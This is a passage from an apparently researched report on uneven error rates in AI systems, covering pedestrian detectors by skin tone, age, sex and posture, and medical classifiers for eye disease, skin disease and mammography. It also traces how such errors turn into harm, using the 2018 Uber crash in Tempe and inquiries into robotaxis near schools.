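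The first version of the paper, from August 2023, reported that the detectors missed darker-skinned pedestrians 7.52 percentage points more often than lighter-skinned ones. Later versions used different models for some of the detectors and found average miss rates of 30.15% for lighter skin and 29.71% for darker skin, a gap of 0.44 points in the other direction. The table gives the early and later miss rates in dry weather as percentages.

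| Detector | Early, lighter | Early, darker | Later, lighter | Later, darker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOX | 6.5 | 33.7 | 4.2 | 3.5 |
| RetinaNet | 8.8 | 33.2 | 6.6 | 3.8 |
| Faster R-CNN | 4.7 | 3.0 | 4.6 | 2.6 |
| Cascade R-CNN | 5.0 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 2.6 |
| ALFNet | 34.7 | 37.0 | 34.9 | 36.9 |
| CSP | 52.9 | 57.1 | 53.1 | 57.0 |
| MGAN | 44.5 | 47.9 | 44.7 | 47.8 |
| PRNet | 51.6 | 53.0 | 52.0 | 52.9 |
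| Average | 26.1 | 33.4 | 25.5 | 25.9 |

Two detectors, YOLOX and RetinaNet, produced almost all of the original gap. Without them, the average gap in dry weather would have been 1.2 points. The revised paper does not explain why their results changed so much. A better version of YOLOX should miss fewer people in both groups, but its miss rate fell by only about 2 points for lighter skin, compared with 30 for darker skin. In the first version, YOLOX and RetinaNet also had exactly the same miss rate for darker skin across all weather conditions, 38.78% (306 of 789 people). That is odd for two detectors of different design, and a technical fault that affected both could explain it. The first models may also have had a real weakness that the later ones lack.

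The later average combines small differences in opposite directions. Across all weather conditions, the four general detectors missed lighter-skinned people more often, by 1.4 to 3.9 points, and the difference is statistically significant for three of them. Three of the four specialised detectors missed darker-skinned people more often, by 1.4 to 3.4 points. However, the data included only 789 darker-skinned people, so differences of up to about 4 points in these detectors could be due to chance.

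Press coverage and King's College London's announcement used the figure from the study's first version. The announcement, *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker-skinned pedestrians say scientists* (2023), gives the skin-tone difference as just over 7.5% and names the shortage of dark-skinned people in training images as a major cause. But the other six detectors in that version had small gaps or none, so a shortage of such images cannot be enough on its own to produce a large gap. *Self-Driving Cars May Be Biased Against Skin Color, Children*, in the trade publication IoT World Today, noted that the study had not yet been peer-reviewed. The journal version, *Bias behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), reports gaps by age and, at night, by sex, and its abstract no longer mentions a skin-tone gap.

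Like the revised result, Wilson and colleagues' results showed almost no difference at loose overlap. Wilson and colleagues did find a gap at strict overlap, but Li and colleagues did not measure how exactly the boxes fit, so their study does not test for that gap.

### Skin tone in photographs and simulated streets

A later study, *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (Pathiraja, Liu and Senanayake, 2024), used stricter overlap thresholds. It tested DETR, a detector based on the transformer, a network design that can relate distant parts of an image. Its images came from FACET, a collection of about 32,000 photographs in which expert reviewers labelled 50,000 people's apparent skin tone on the Monk scale. The main measure was the share of people found, averaged over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

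DETR did best on the lightest skin and worst on the darkest. It still generally did better on lighter skin when the researchers drew 1,000 images at random for each shade, so the small number of dark-skinned people in the test cannot be the only cause. Artificially darkening the photographs lowered performance for every shade but left the order much the same. However, the researchers found the advantage for lighter skin only in well-lit photographs, and no significant difference between skin tones in those that reviewers had marked as dimly lit.

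The result reversed in a further test. False boxes belong to no group, so Pathiraja and colleagues kept only images in which all labelled people had the same skin tone, and counted every false box in an image against that tone. In these images, DETR did better on darker skin by every measure except the average confidence of its correct boxes. The researchers suspect that a person's chance of being found depends on who else is in the picture. Alternatively, the selection may have made the task easier or harder. Images with a single labelled person always pass the filter and crowds usually don't, so the remaining images of each skin tone may differ in how crowded they are.

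To control for such differences, they used Carla, a driving simulator that can show the same town in the same weather with different pedestrians. Each run used one type of pedestrian and one level of fog, and produced about 1,000 images. Skin tone made little difference, but this is weak evidence because the comparison used only one simulated person for each skin tone, and their similar clothes left only the face and hands bare. The researchers also examined which parts of the image DETR relied on for two people whose heads were hidden. It appeared to use the whole body, which might explain why skin tone mattered so little.

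These studies do not establish that current detectors miss darker-skinned pedestrians more often. The evidence that detectors draw less exact boxes around these pedestrians is somewhat better, but it comes from one study of 100 people and another of photographs, in which the direction of the difference depended on which images the researchers kept.

### Children

The age gap hardly changed when Li and colleagues revised their paper. The later version covers 19,524 adults and 591 children, all at least 50 pixels tall and with little or no occlusion. Two annotators independently judged from the images who was a child, and they agreed closely. The table shows the miss rates in percent.

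| Detector | Adults | Children | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOX | 12.6 | 42.5 | 29.8 |
| RetinaNet | 14.4 | 44.3 | 30.0 |
| Faster R-CNN | 5.2 | 26.1 | 20.8 |
| Cascade R-CNN | 5.1 | 26.6 | 21.4 |
| ALFNet | 36.6 | 53.5 | 16.9 |
| CSP | 37.7 | 50.4 | 12.7 |
| MGAN | 33.6 | 46.5 | 13.0 |
| PRNet | 44.7 | 61.3 | 16.6 |
| Average | 23.8 | 43.9 | 20.1 |

All eight detectors missed children more often than adults in each of the four datasets, and the difference was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset. Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN missed the fewest children but had the largest relative gap, since they were about five times as likely to miss a child as an adult. CSP had the smallest gap mainly because it missed so many adults.

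Older detectors also tended to miss children more often than adults. Brandão (2019), in *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*, compared 33 detectors, most of them from before neural networks became standard. He labelled age and sex in the test images of the INRIA Person Dataset, which show streets and other urban places but were not taken from a car. Children had a higher miss rate than adults with 27 of the 33 detectors, including all of the 24 best, for which the average difference was 7 percentage points.

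The age difference was statistically significant (P = 0.043), but this P value treats the 33 methods as separate observations. All of them were tested on the same 589 people, about 41 (7%) of whom were children. Brandão's results show that many methods performed poorly on these particular children. Li and colleagues' test, with 591 children from several cities, is much better evidence that children in general are harder for detectors.

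Brandão also reports that the most accurate method had one of the widest gaps, with a miss rate for children 1.83 times that for adults. It still detected more children than the next-best method. A carmaker that chose a detector only for its small error gap could therefore end up with one that misses more children.

The two main explanations for the age gap are that children are smaller than adults and that they are rare in street images. A person's height in an image is roughly proportional to their real height divided by their distance from the camera, so a 110 cm child at 20 metres looks as tall as a 170 cm adult at 31 metres. Li and colleagues found that both children and missed pedestrians tend to have small bounding boxes. This suggests that size may contribute to the gap, but they did not compare children with adults whose boxes were the same size.

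In Pathiraja and colleagues' simulation, DETR did worse on children than on adults at every level of fog, but the difference in confidence disappeared for pedestrians close to the vehicle. This is evidence against the explanation that the detector had simply seen too few children to know what they look like, because nearby children should then have been a problem as well. However, confidence was measured only for people the detector found, so the result doesn't show whether the detector missed some nearby children altogether.

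Size in the image would also explain why the most accurate detectors have the largest relative gap. A good detector finds nearly everyone who appears large, so most of the people it misses appear small, and children make up a larger share of them.

Detectors may also make more errors on children because the training data contain few of them. Only 3% of the people with age labels in Li and colleagues' images are children. Brandão points out that 18% of the French population is under 15 and that children are often in school when cameras record the streets. He suggests that the best methods may have adapted too closely to the appearance of adults. But none of these studies varied the number of children in the training data, unlike Larrazabal and colleagues, who varied the number of women in their chest X-ray training data. The latest version of Li and colleagues' paper reduces the number of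 adults only in the test images, so it doesn't test the effect of the training data.

Posture is a third possible reason that detectors miss children more often than adults, since children run, play and bend down more. Children's small size in the images is the best-supported explanation so far, but it is unknown how much their scarcity in the training data adds. If size is the main cause, higher-resolution images may help more than additional pictures of children.

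### Darkness, rain and fog

Across all conditions, Li and colleagues found that detectors missed women 1.2 percentage points more often than men, a difference that was not statistically significant. Brandão had found a 1-point difference, also not significant. The gap was wider at night. The table shows Li and colleagues' miss rates in percent, averaged over the eight detectors.

| Group | Day | Night |
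|---|---|---|
| Men | 17.2 | 33.2 |
| Women | 17.3 | 36.6 |
| Adults | 18.8 | 37.7 |
| Children | 41.3 | 63.2 |
| Lighter skin | 27.3 | 47.2 |
| Darker skin | 27.2 | 44.0 |

All eight detectors missed women more often than men at night, and the difference was statistically significant for six. It was clearest in night images from EuroCity Persons and weaker in BDD100K, so it may depend on the place or the camera. The detectors also missed women more often than men in low-contrast images, where pixel brightness varies little. Darker clothing could be one reason, but Li and colleagues did not record what people wore.

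The gap between children and adults widened from 22 points by day to 25 at night. Judging from the percentages, the night figure comes from about 71 children. In the revised results, detectors missed lighter-skinned people more often than darker-skinned people at night, by 3.2 points on average. This contradicts the university's announcement, which says that the bias against dark-skinned pedestrians grows in poor light. Wilson and colleagues' small night sample also shows more misses for lighter-skinned people. But Li and colleagues' percentages imply only about 119 darker-skinned people at night, too few to establish an average difference of 3.2 points. Low contrast had no consistent effect on the skin-tone gap. It made darker-skinned people harder to find for CSP and PRNet, and lighter-skinned people harder to find for RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN.

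Rain raised the average miss rate for adults from 17.9% to 29.1%, almost entirely because the four specialised detectors did much worse. Faster R-CNN missed 4.4% of adults in dry weather and 4.9% in rain, while MGAN's miss rate rose from 26.5% to 53.0%. The gap between children and adults barely changed. Every miss rate for children in rain is a multiple of 5%, so the rainy images probably include only about 20 children, too few to reveal a moderate effect. There were too few images of fog or snow to test.

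Pathiraja and colleagues' simulator filled part of this gap. As the fog thickened, DETR detected fewer people, and the differences between women and men and between children and adults tended to shrink. A detector that misses nearly everyone can't differ much between groups, so the smaller differences don't mean that fog makes it safer for children. The simulator has only 50 pedestrian models, and its cloudy weather setting darkens the sky but brightens the street, so the researchers considered that setting unsuitable for comparing groups.

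Detectors had lower miss rates and smaller gaps between groups by day than at night, so Li and colleagues suggest that brighter images might improve both accuracy and fairness. They propose adjusting brightness and contrast before detection. This might not work, because editing a dark image cannot restore detail that the camera never recorded.

### Posture and hidden body parts

Two people of the same age and sex can have different chances of being detected because one is walking and the other is standing still. Khoshkdahan and colleagues tested this with 194,909 pedestrians in images from 31 European cities. Annotators had marked the position of 17 points on each body, mostly joints, and the direction the person faced. The researchers derived the posture automatically. They used aligned legs as a sign that someone was standing, because a single image cannot show movement. Legs counted as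 aligned if neither knee was bent by more than 12 degrees and the legs did not spread apart. Elbows counted as bent if at least one was bent by 90 degrees or more.

They tested eight detectors, five designed for pedestrians and three versions of YOLOv12, a general detector from 2025. The table shows the average difference in miss rates at a confidence threshold of 0.25, where the detectors missed 22.5% of all pedestrians.

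| Harder posture | Easier posture | Difference in miss rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Legs aligned (39% of people) | Legs apart or bent (61%) | 6.8 |
| Elbows straight (75%) | Elbow bent (25%) | 4.9 |
| Seen from the side (31%) | Seen from the front (39%) | 3.0 |
| Seen from the side (31%) | Seen from behind (30%) | 6.3 |

The side view matters most for safety because people crossing in front of a car usually appear from the side. All these differences are statistically significant, but with so many pedestrians even a tiny difference would be. Khoshkdahan and colleagues therefore also calculated Cohen's $h$, which measures the distance between two rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ regardless of the number of people:

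$$h = 2\left|\arcsin\sqrt{p_1} - \arcsin\sqrt{p_2}\right|$$

By convention, an effect size of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The average effect sizes for posture were between 0.07 and 0.16, but some detectors had larger gaps. At the same threshold, the larger of the two general YOLOv12 models had a miss rate 12.1 percentage points higher for people with aligned legs than for others.

When the researchers kept only people more than 110 pixels tall, every difference kept the same direction and the averages changed by less than 1.5 points, so small boxes do not explain these results. Scarcity isn't an obvious explanation either, because detectors missed people with straight elbows more often, although straight elbows are three times as common as bent ones in these images. The shares could be different in the images that the detectors learned from, but a neutral arm position is unlikely to be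 rare anywhere. More likely, spread legs and bent arms give a person a more distinctive outline, whereas someone standing upright can resemble a post.

Further training can reduce one gap and widen another. Khoshkdahan and colleagues trained the smaller YOLOv12 model further on CityPersons, a collection of European street images. At a threshold of 0.75, this reduced the leg gap from 12.6 to 6.8 points and the elbow gap from 7.7 to 4.3. But the gap between people seen from the side and people seen from behind grew from 7.7 to 11.5 points.

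Hidden body parts affected detection much more than posture did. On average, the detectors' miss rate was 21.1 percentage points higher when a person's hip, knee or ankle was hidden than when that joint was visible. The difference was 12.2 points for shoulders, elbows and wrists, and 4.7 points for eyes, ears and nose.

The comparison shows which pedestrians are at risk, but not how much each joint contributes. A body part counted as hidden even if the person's own body covered it, so everyone seen from behind was counted as having a hidden nose. Detectors find such people relatively easily, so these figures do not mean that the head is unimportant to a detector. The differences for individual joints also cannot be added up, because a car that hides someone's ankles usually hides the knees as well.

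The study has no labels for age, sex or skin tone, so it cannot show whether posture accounts for any of the gaps between those groups. However, people with bent knees and elbows had lower miss rates, which makes it less likely that detectors miss children more often because children run and bend their limbs. Crouching and sitting may be different, since the study did not examine them separately.

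None of these tests reported miss rates for people using wheelchairs, walking frames, canes or other mobility aids. Li and colleagues name disability as an attribute that future datasets should record. There is reason to expect more misses for wheelchair users, because a person is shorter in the image when seated than when standing, and parts of the chair can hide the hips and legs. But a detector could learn to use the chair's distinctive shape as a sign of a person if its training images included enough wheelchair users.

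## From classifier error to harm in clinics and on roads

A wrong output harms someone only if nothing corrects it in time. In a clinic, the classifier needs a usable image, a doctor usually sees the output, and the patient may not return for further tests. On the road, a car takes many images a second, combines them with data from other sensors, and needs enough distance to stop. Each of these factors can shrink or widen the difference in risk between two groups.

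### Images the classifier rejects

Some programs give no result if an image is too dark or blurred. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics that used a Google program to look for diabetic retinopathy in photographs of the eye. Conditions in the clinics affected how well the program worked, and it rejected many photographs as ungradable. Thailand has few specialists to examine patients when the program gives no result. Fudzilla, a technology news site, puts the number at about 200 for some 4.5 million patients with diabetes.

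Patients whose images are rejected as ungradable need another appointment, and some will not go, so any disease they have may be missed. In a later Thai study, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, 2,412 of 7,651 patients (31.5%) were referred, and an ungradable image was one possible reason.

Suppose that 100 people in each of two groups have the disease, and that the program misses 10% of those whose images it accepts. It rejects 10 images in group A and 30 in group B, and half of the people with rejected images never see a specialist. In group A, 14 people go undetected, 9 because of a miss and 5 because of a rejection. In group B, 22 go undetected, 7 because of a miss and 15 because of a rejection. A test that counted only accepted images would show the same 10% miss rate in both groups. Rejections are unlikely to be spread evenly, since cataracts, for example,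 cloud the photograph and are more common in older people.

### What doctors do with the classifier's answer

How much of a classifier's error gap reaches patients depends on how far doctors follow it. Let $m$ be the classifier's miss rate in a group. Let $a$ be the share of sick patients whom the doctor also misses after the classifier has missed them, and $c$ the share whom the doctor misses although the classifier flagged them. Together they miss

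$$M = m\,a + (1-m)\,c$$

and if $a$ and $c$ are the same in both groups, the remaining gap is

$$M_B - M_A = (m_B - m_A)(a - c)$$

A doctor who always followed the classifier would have $a = 1$ and $c = 0$ and would pass on the whole gap.

An experiment on lung cancer detection, *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, gives a rough estimate of $a$. For four chest X-rays that showed disease, the researchers gave radiologists a false AI result of "normal". Radiologists missed 2.7% of these cases without AI, and between 21% and 33% with the false result, depending on the version of the experiment. Four X-rays are too few for a precise estimate, but the increase was statistically significant in all three versions.

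Suppose $a$ = 27% and $c$ = 1% (the value of $c$ is a guess), and the classifier misses 10% of group A and 30% of group B, as in the first worked example. The doctor and classifier together then miss 3.6% of group A and 8.8% of group B, so the doctor has cut the gap from 20 percentage points to about 5. But if the same doctor working alone would have missed 2.7% of each group, the classifier has created a gap and raised the miss rate in both groups.

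Doctors' own accuracy can also differ between groups of patients. In *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024) recruited 389 dermatologists and 459 primary-care doctors for an online experiment with 364 photographs, most showing one of eight inflammatory-looking skin diseases. Participants typed up to three diagnoses, then saw a classifier's suggestion, which they could adopt or ignore. The basic version of this classifier was right 47% of the time, with similar accuracy for all skin types.

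Before seeing the classifier's suggestions, participants were 4 percentage points less accurate on dark skin (types V and VI) than on lighter skin. The suggestions raised the accuracy of dermatologists' leading diagnosis from 27% to 36%, and that of primary-care doctors from 13% to 22%. Although the classifier itself had almost no error gap between skin tones, its suggestions widened the primary-care doctors' gap by 5 points. The dermatologists' gap did not widen significantly.

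Groh and colleagues suggest that generalists know less about which diseases they can rule out on dark skin, and so make poorer use of the classifier's suggestions. This explanation is plausible but not established. The classifier's effect on the skin-tone gap differed significantly between the two kinds of doctor when the researchers counted every diagnosis on a doctor's list (P = 0.03), but not when they counted only the leading diagnosis (P = 0.23).

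Participants also used the button for replacing their leading diagnosis 9 percentage points less often when it was at the bottom of the list instead of the top. Referrals may make up for part of the gap, since primary-care doctors were 4.4 percentage points more likely to want a dermatologist's opinion when the patient had dark skin. The experiment could not measure this effect, and its participants saw only a single photograph, without the questions and physical examination of a normal visit.

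### False alarms in breast screening

In breast screening, the most common harm from a classifier's errors is a false alarm, which can lead to more imaging, a biopsy and weeks of worry. Nguyen, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Patient Characteristics Impact Performance of AI Algorithm*, ran a commercial program on mammograms of 4,855 women at one American hospital. None of the women developed cancer in the following two years, so every positive result was a false positive. The program was ProFound AI 3.0, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Study of Mammography AI Software Notes 50 Percent Higher Likelihood*. It gives a case score for how likely the images are to show cancer, and a risk score for cancer within the next year.

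| Group | Compared with | Score | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | White | Case | 1.5 (1.2–1.8) |
| Asian | White | Case | 0.7 (0.5–0.9) |
| Aged 71–80 | Aged 51–60 | Case | 1.9 (1.5–2.5) |
| Aged 41–50 | Aged 51–60 | Case | 0.6 (0.5–0.7) |
| Black | White | Risk | 1.5 (1.0–2.0) |
| Aged 61–70 | Aged 51–60 | Risk | 3.5 (2.4–5.1) |
| Extremely dense breasts | Fatty breasts | Risk | 2.8 (1.3–5.8) |

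An odds ratio of 1.5 means that the odds of a false positive, $p/(1-p)$ for a probability $p$, are 50% higher for Black patients than for white patients. The probability itself rises by less than 50%, although the headline in Diagnostic Imaging reads as if false positives were 50% more common. If 10% of white patients had a false positive, about 14% of Black patients would, and if 40% of white patients had one, 50% of Black patients would.

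The study included no cancers, so it cannot show whether the program also missed fewer cancers in Black women, as it would if it simply gave them higher scores. The program analysed the mammograms after the fact, so its results led to no recalls. Nguyen and colleagues warn that recalls of Black patients could rise if radiologists get used to the program's advice from experience with white patients.

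*Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* (Ambinder, Paulbeck and colleagues, 2026) examined 24,427 screening mammograms taken at Johns Hopkins after radiologists there began using Transpara, a program that sorts mammograms into low, intermediate and elevated risk. The study compared women who had had breast surgery, or who had a small marker left in the breast after a biopsy, with everyone else.

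| | Neither | Surgery | Biopsy marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 19,287 | 2,647 | 2,493 |
| Cancer-free women rated elevated | 2.7% | 5.9% | 6.2% |
| Cancers rated intermediate or elevated | 92.1% | 90.5% | 90.0% |
| Cancers among those rated elevated | 13.6% | 5.5% | 4.9% |

The false-positive rate more than doubled in both groups, and the program sometimes flagged the marker or the scar itself. Sensitivity hardly changed, but the estimates for these two groups rest on only 21 and 20 cancers.

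In both groups, women with false alarms were less likely to be white than women whom the program correctly rated lower. Among women with a biopsy marker, 53% of those with false alarms were white, compared with 65% of those correctly rated lower. This would mean a false-positive rate of about 10% for other women and 6% for white women. The result needs checking, because the numbers of women in the racial comparison add up to more than the study's totals for each group.

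Radiologists at Johns Hopkins make the final decision on recalls, and they evidently disregard many of the program's warnings, since it rated more than a third of all cancer-free women intermediate or elevated. This protects patients from false alarms, but it can also lead radiologists to dismiss a correct warning. The program had marked the right place for three of the 18 cancers that radiologists missed and that were found within a year. The study measured the program's ratings but not how many extra recalls they caused, so the doubled false-positive rate could have had a large effect on patients or very little.

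A British test of a different program was more favourable. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran Google's system on 115,973 older mammograms from five National Health Service screening services. The system detected 54% of cancers, including ones diagnosed up to 39 months later, compared with 44% for the first human reader. They found no systematic disparities by age, ethnicity, deprivation or breast density. However, their main test compared the program with the human reader inside each group, so the program would still pass if both did worse for the same group. Some groups also had too few cancers for precise estimates. For the 1,132 women of mixed ethnicity, the program's sensitivity was 4.8 points below the reader's, with a confidence interval from 16 points below to no difference.

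Kelly and colleagues then ran the program on new patients at 12 sites without showing its results to the doctors treating them. It would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, against 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader, so the team raised the threshold after about two weeks. They had set the original threshold using mammograms from 2016, but the new ones were from 2023. Equipment may have contributed to the high recall rates, since in the older data the program recalled 10.9% of women scanned on a newer model and 6.3% on an older model from the same manufacturer. Women can therefore face different numbers of false alarms because their hospitals bought different machines. A new threshold may not fix this, as *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* reports that a program still performed considerably worse on Philips machines than on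 Siemens and GE ones when each make had its own threshold.

Such programs can raise or lower recalls overall, depending on how hospitals use them. The meta-analysis *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports changes from a 21% fall to a 13% rise, and attributes the difference to where screening services set the threshold and how they settle disagreements. A program can also change which women get false alarms. Hall (2025) describes a comparison of 3,183 examinations in which women with false alarms from the software alone were a third less likely to have dense breasts than those with false alarms from radiologists.

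### Who gets a second look

Follow-up checks often correct one kind of error but not the other. Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* describes an evaluation in England's eye screening programme in which software replaced the first human grader. People checked every image that the software marked as diseased, but only a random 10% of those it marked as healthy. They could therefore correct nearly all the false alarms but at most a tenth of the misses. If the software's miss rates differed by 20 points between two groups, this check would reduce the gap to 18 points at best. In the later Thai study, specialists rechecked every image, which can also catch misses but saves much less work.

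Patients can also respond differently to the same result. *Patient Perception of Artificial Intelligence Use in Interpretation of Screening Mammograms* asked people what they would do if AI and a radiologist disagreed about a mammogram. When the AI result was normal and the radiologist's was abnormal, the odds of agreeing to a follow-up examination were 0.30 times as high for Black participants and 0.22 times as high for Asian participants as for white participants. People might act differently after a real recall than they say they would in a survey, but these answers suggest that a classifier's miss could still do harm after a radiologist has noticed the cancer.

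### From a missed frame to a collision

The research detectors in Li and colleagues' study missed about 44% of children and 24% of adults in single images. A car's camera takes perhaps 10 to 30 images a second. If each miss were independent of the last, the chance of missing the same child in ten consecutive images would be $0.44^{10}$, or about 0.03%. The chance for an adult would be even lower, and the gap between the two would almost vanish.

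A detector's misses in successive images are not independent. A child who is hard to see in one image because of darkness or a parked car will probably be hard to see in the next. If 5% of children were undetectable in every image, at least 5% would go unseen however many images the car took. A detector that missed the same 5% of children in every image would have the same single-image miss rate as one that missed each child in 5% of images, so that rate alone can't show how many children would go unseen across a series of images.

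A driving system also links detections from successive images, a step called tracking, so it can follow a person even if the detector misses them in a few images, and estimate where they are going. Many self-driving cars add lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and radar, which uses radio waves and also measures speed. Neither needs daylight, so they may help most in the dark, where cameras do worst, although a child is a smaller target than an adult for both sensors.

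What matters in the end is whether the car recognises the danger early enough. At speed $v$, with a delay $t$ before the brakes act and a deceleration $b$, it needs a distance of

$$d = v\,t + \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

to stop. Suppose a detector finds people once they reach a certain height in the image, which happens at 60 metres for a 170 cm adult and at 39 metres for a 110 cm child. With a delay of one second and a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, a car travelling at 45 mph needs 49 metres. It would stop in time for the adult but hit the child at about 27 mph. At 25 mph the car needs only 20 metres and would stop for both. The same detector with the same gap would thus be much more dangerous to children on a fast road than on a slow one.

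### The 2018 death in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had a lidar unit, eight radars and eleven cameras. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the car's software did in the last seconds before the crash. The table is based on the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

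| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
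| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The sensors detected Herzberg when the car was roughly 110 metres away, and at 44 mph it could have stopped in less than half that distance. But every time the software changed its classification, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was moving across the road. The design also made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The software could predict such a crossing from someone's speed, but only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

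When the software detected the danger, 1.2 seconds before impact, it delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it feared false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. By the time the delay ended, the car could no longer avoid the pedestrian within its braking limits, and the software was not designed to brake hard just to soften an impact. It sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

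Other safeguards could have kept this error from causing harm. The human operator had been looking at her phone, and the investigators named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. They also faulted Uber's safety practices. Whenever Uber's system took control of the car, it switched off Volvo's automatic braking. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. It found that, with perfectly working sensors, its braking would have avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Uber estimated that its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact (Fortune, 2019).

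Herzberg's death alone can't show that the system is worse for one group than another, and the investigators did not test for that. The case does show that a car can kill a person even when its detector finds them in time. A study that counts a miss only when the detector doesn't mark the person at all might have counted Herzberg as detected. The case also shows that a rule about where people walk can create unequal risk even if the cameras see everyone equally well. If some neighbourhoods have fewer crosswalks, their residents would bear more of that risk.

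### Automatic braking and reflective clothing

Many ordinary cars now brake automatically for pedestrians. According to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American insurers, these systems reduce pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but have a negligible effect on dark roads, and most fatal pedestrian crashes happen at night. *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) describes IIHS tests in which three 2023 car models drove at 25 mph towards an adult-sized dummy crossing the road.

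The table shows how much two of the cars slowed down on average with their low beams on, both on an unlit road and with the crossing lit to 20 lux, the level the US government recommends.

| Dummy's clothing | Honda, unlit | Honda, lit | Mazda, unlit | Mazda, lit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0% | 39% | 30% | 84% |
| White | 0% | 62% | 38% | 32% |
| Reflective jacket | 0% | 0% | 53% | 62% |
| Reflective strips on limbs | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

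The Honda hit the dummy in 84% of all runs and the Mazda in 88%. Neither slowed at all in runs with the strips, which resemble those on road workers' clothing and help human drivers recognise a moving person. The third car, a Subaru, avoided the dummy in every run except one with strips under weaker lighting, and even then it slowed by 82%.

IIHS researchers suspect that the moving strips confused the sensors, but they don't know why the Honda and Mazda failed. The training images may have included too few people in reflective clothing. This test measures whether the whole car stops in time, which a single-image miss rate does not. It covers only three models, and the dummy wore black clothes with strips added, whereas workers usually wear bright orange or yellow.

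Tests by AAA, an American motoring association, suggest that vehicles' braking for pedestrians at night is improving quickly. AASHTO Journal's *AAA: Pedestrian Safety Systems for Vehicles Improving* reports that the share of night-time collisions avoided rose from zero in 2019 to 60% in 2025. The effect of high-visibility clothing again varied widely, from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection.

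### Robotaxis and children

Two American investigations in 2026 concern how robotaxis drive near school buses and schools, not whether they fail to see children. On November 6, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, opened an inquiry covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, Waymo's robotaxis had driven past stopped school buses with flashing red lights and extended stop arms in Atlanta and Austin. Waymo said it had fully deployed a software fix by November 17, 2025, but most of the reported incidents happened after that date. Its recall filing listed no collisions. Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (2026) describes a separate federal inquiry into whether Tesla's driverless taxis exceed speed limits near schools.

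These errors endanger children more than adults because of where they happen. A robotaxi could detect children and adults equally well and still put children at greater risk if it misapplied the rules around school buses. Speeding near a school also lengthens the braking distance where child pedestrians are most common. Neither inquiry, however, is evidence that robotaxis detect children less reliably than adults.

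### Do carmakers' systems share the research models' bias?

In Government Technology's *Are driverless cars less effective at spotting kids and people of color?*, Jie Zhang, who worked on Li and colleagues' study, acknowledges that driverless car manufacturers keep the details of their software secret. But because they usually build on the same open-source systems, she is "quite sure that they are running into the same issues of bias". A Waymo spokesperson replied that its cars also use lidar and radar, which pick up details that cameras would struggle to capture.

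Shared open-source code is weak evidence of a shared bias, because a detector's errors also depend on its training images, resolution and threshold. The skin-tone gap that the article repeats disappeared when Zhang's team changed some of the models. A shared bias is more plausible for children, whom all eight detectors missed more often than adults, but the size of that gap varied widely between detectors. The three cars in the reflective-clothing tests also differed enormously on the same task.

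Waymo's answer doesn't settle the matter either. Extra sensors may well narrow the gap, but the spokesperson gave no detection rates for children and adults, and Uber's car had lidar and radar too. The answer also doesn't apply to cheaper systems that rely mainly on a camera.

Testers could check the claim on a track without access to anyone's software. They would drive production cars towards child and adult dummies at several speeds, by day and at night, and publish how often each car stopped. IIHS already uses dummies of both sizes in its standard ratings. Testing the effect of skin tone would require dummies that look realistic to every sensor and differ only in skin tone.

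The US database of fatal crashes records the age and sex of every person killed. But comparing collision rates for children and adults also requires knowing how many of each the cars encountered and whether an automated system was in control. Robotaxi companies have to report crashes to NHTSA, but those reports need careful reading. In The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard*, the summary of a Waymo report from July 2026 gives the pedestrian's injury but not their age or race, and another car, not the robotaxi, had hit the pedestrian.

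The small number of collisions is a further obstacle. If children make up 5% of the pedestrians a fleet encounters, and 4 of the 40 pedestrians it hits are children, that is twice the expected number. But even if the fleet were equally safe for children and adults, at least 4 of the 40 would be children about one time in seven. Companies could provide better evidence by publishing the distance at which their cars first recognise children and adults, because every encounter would supply a measurement, even without a collision.

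## Testing a classifier for unequal errors

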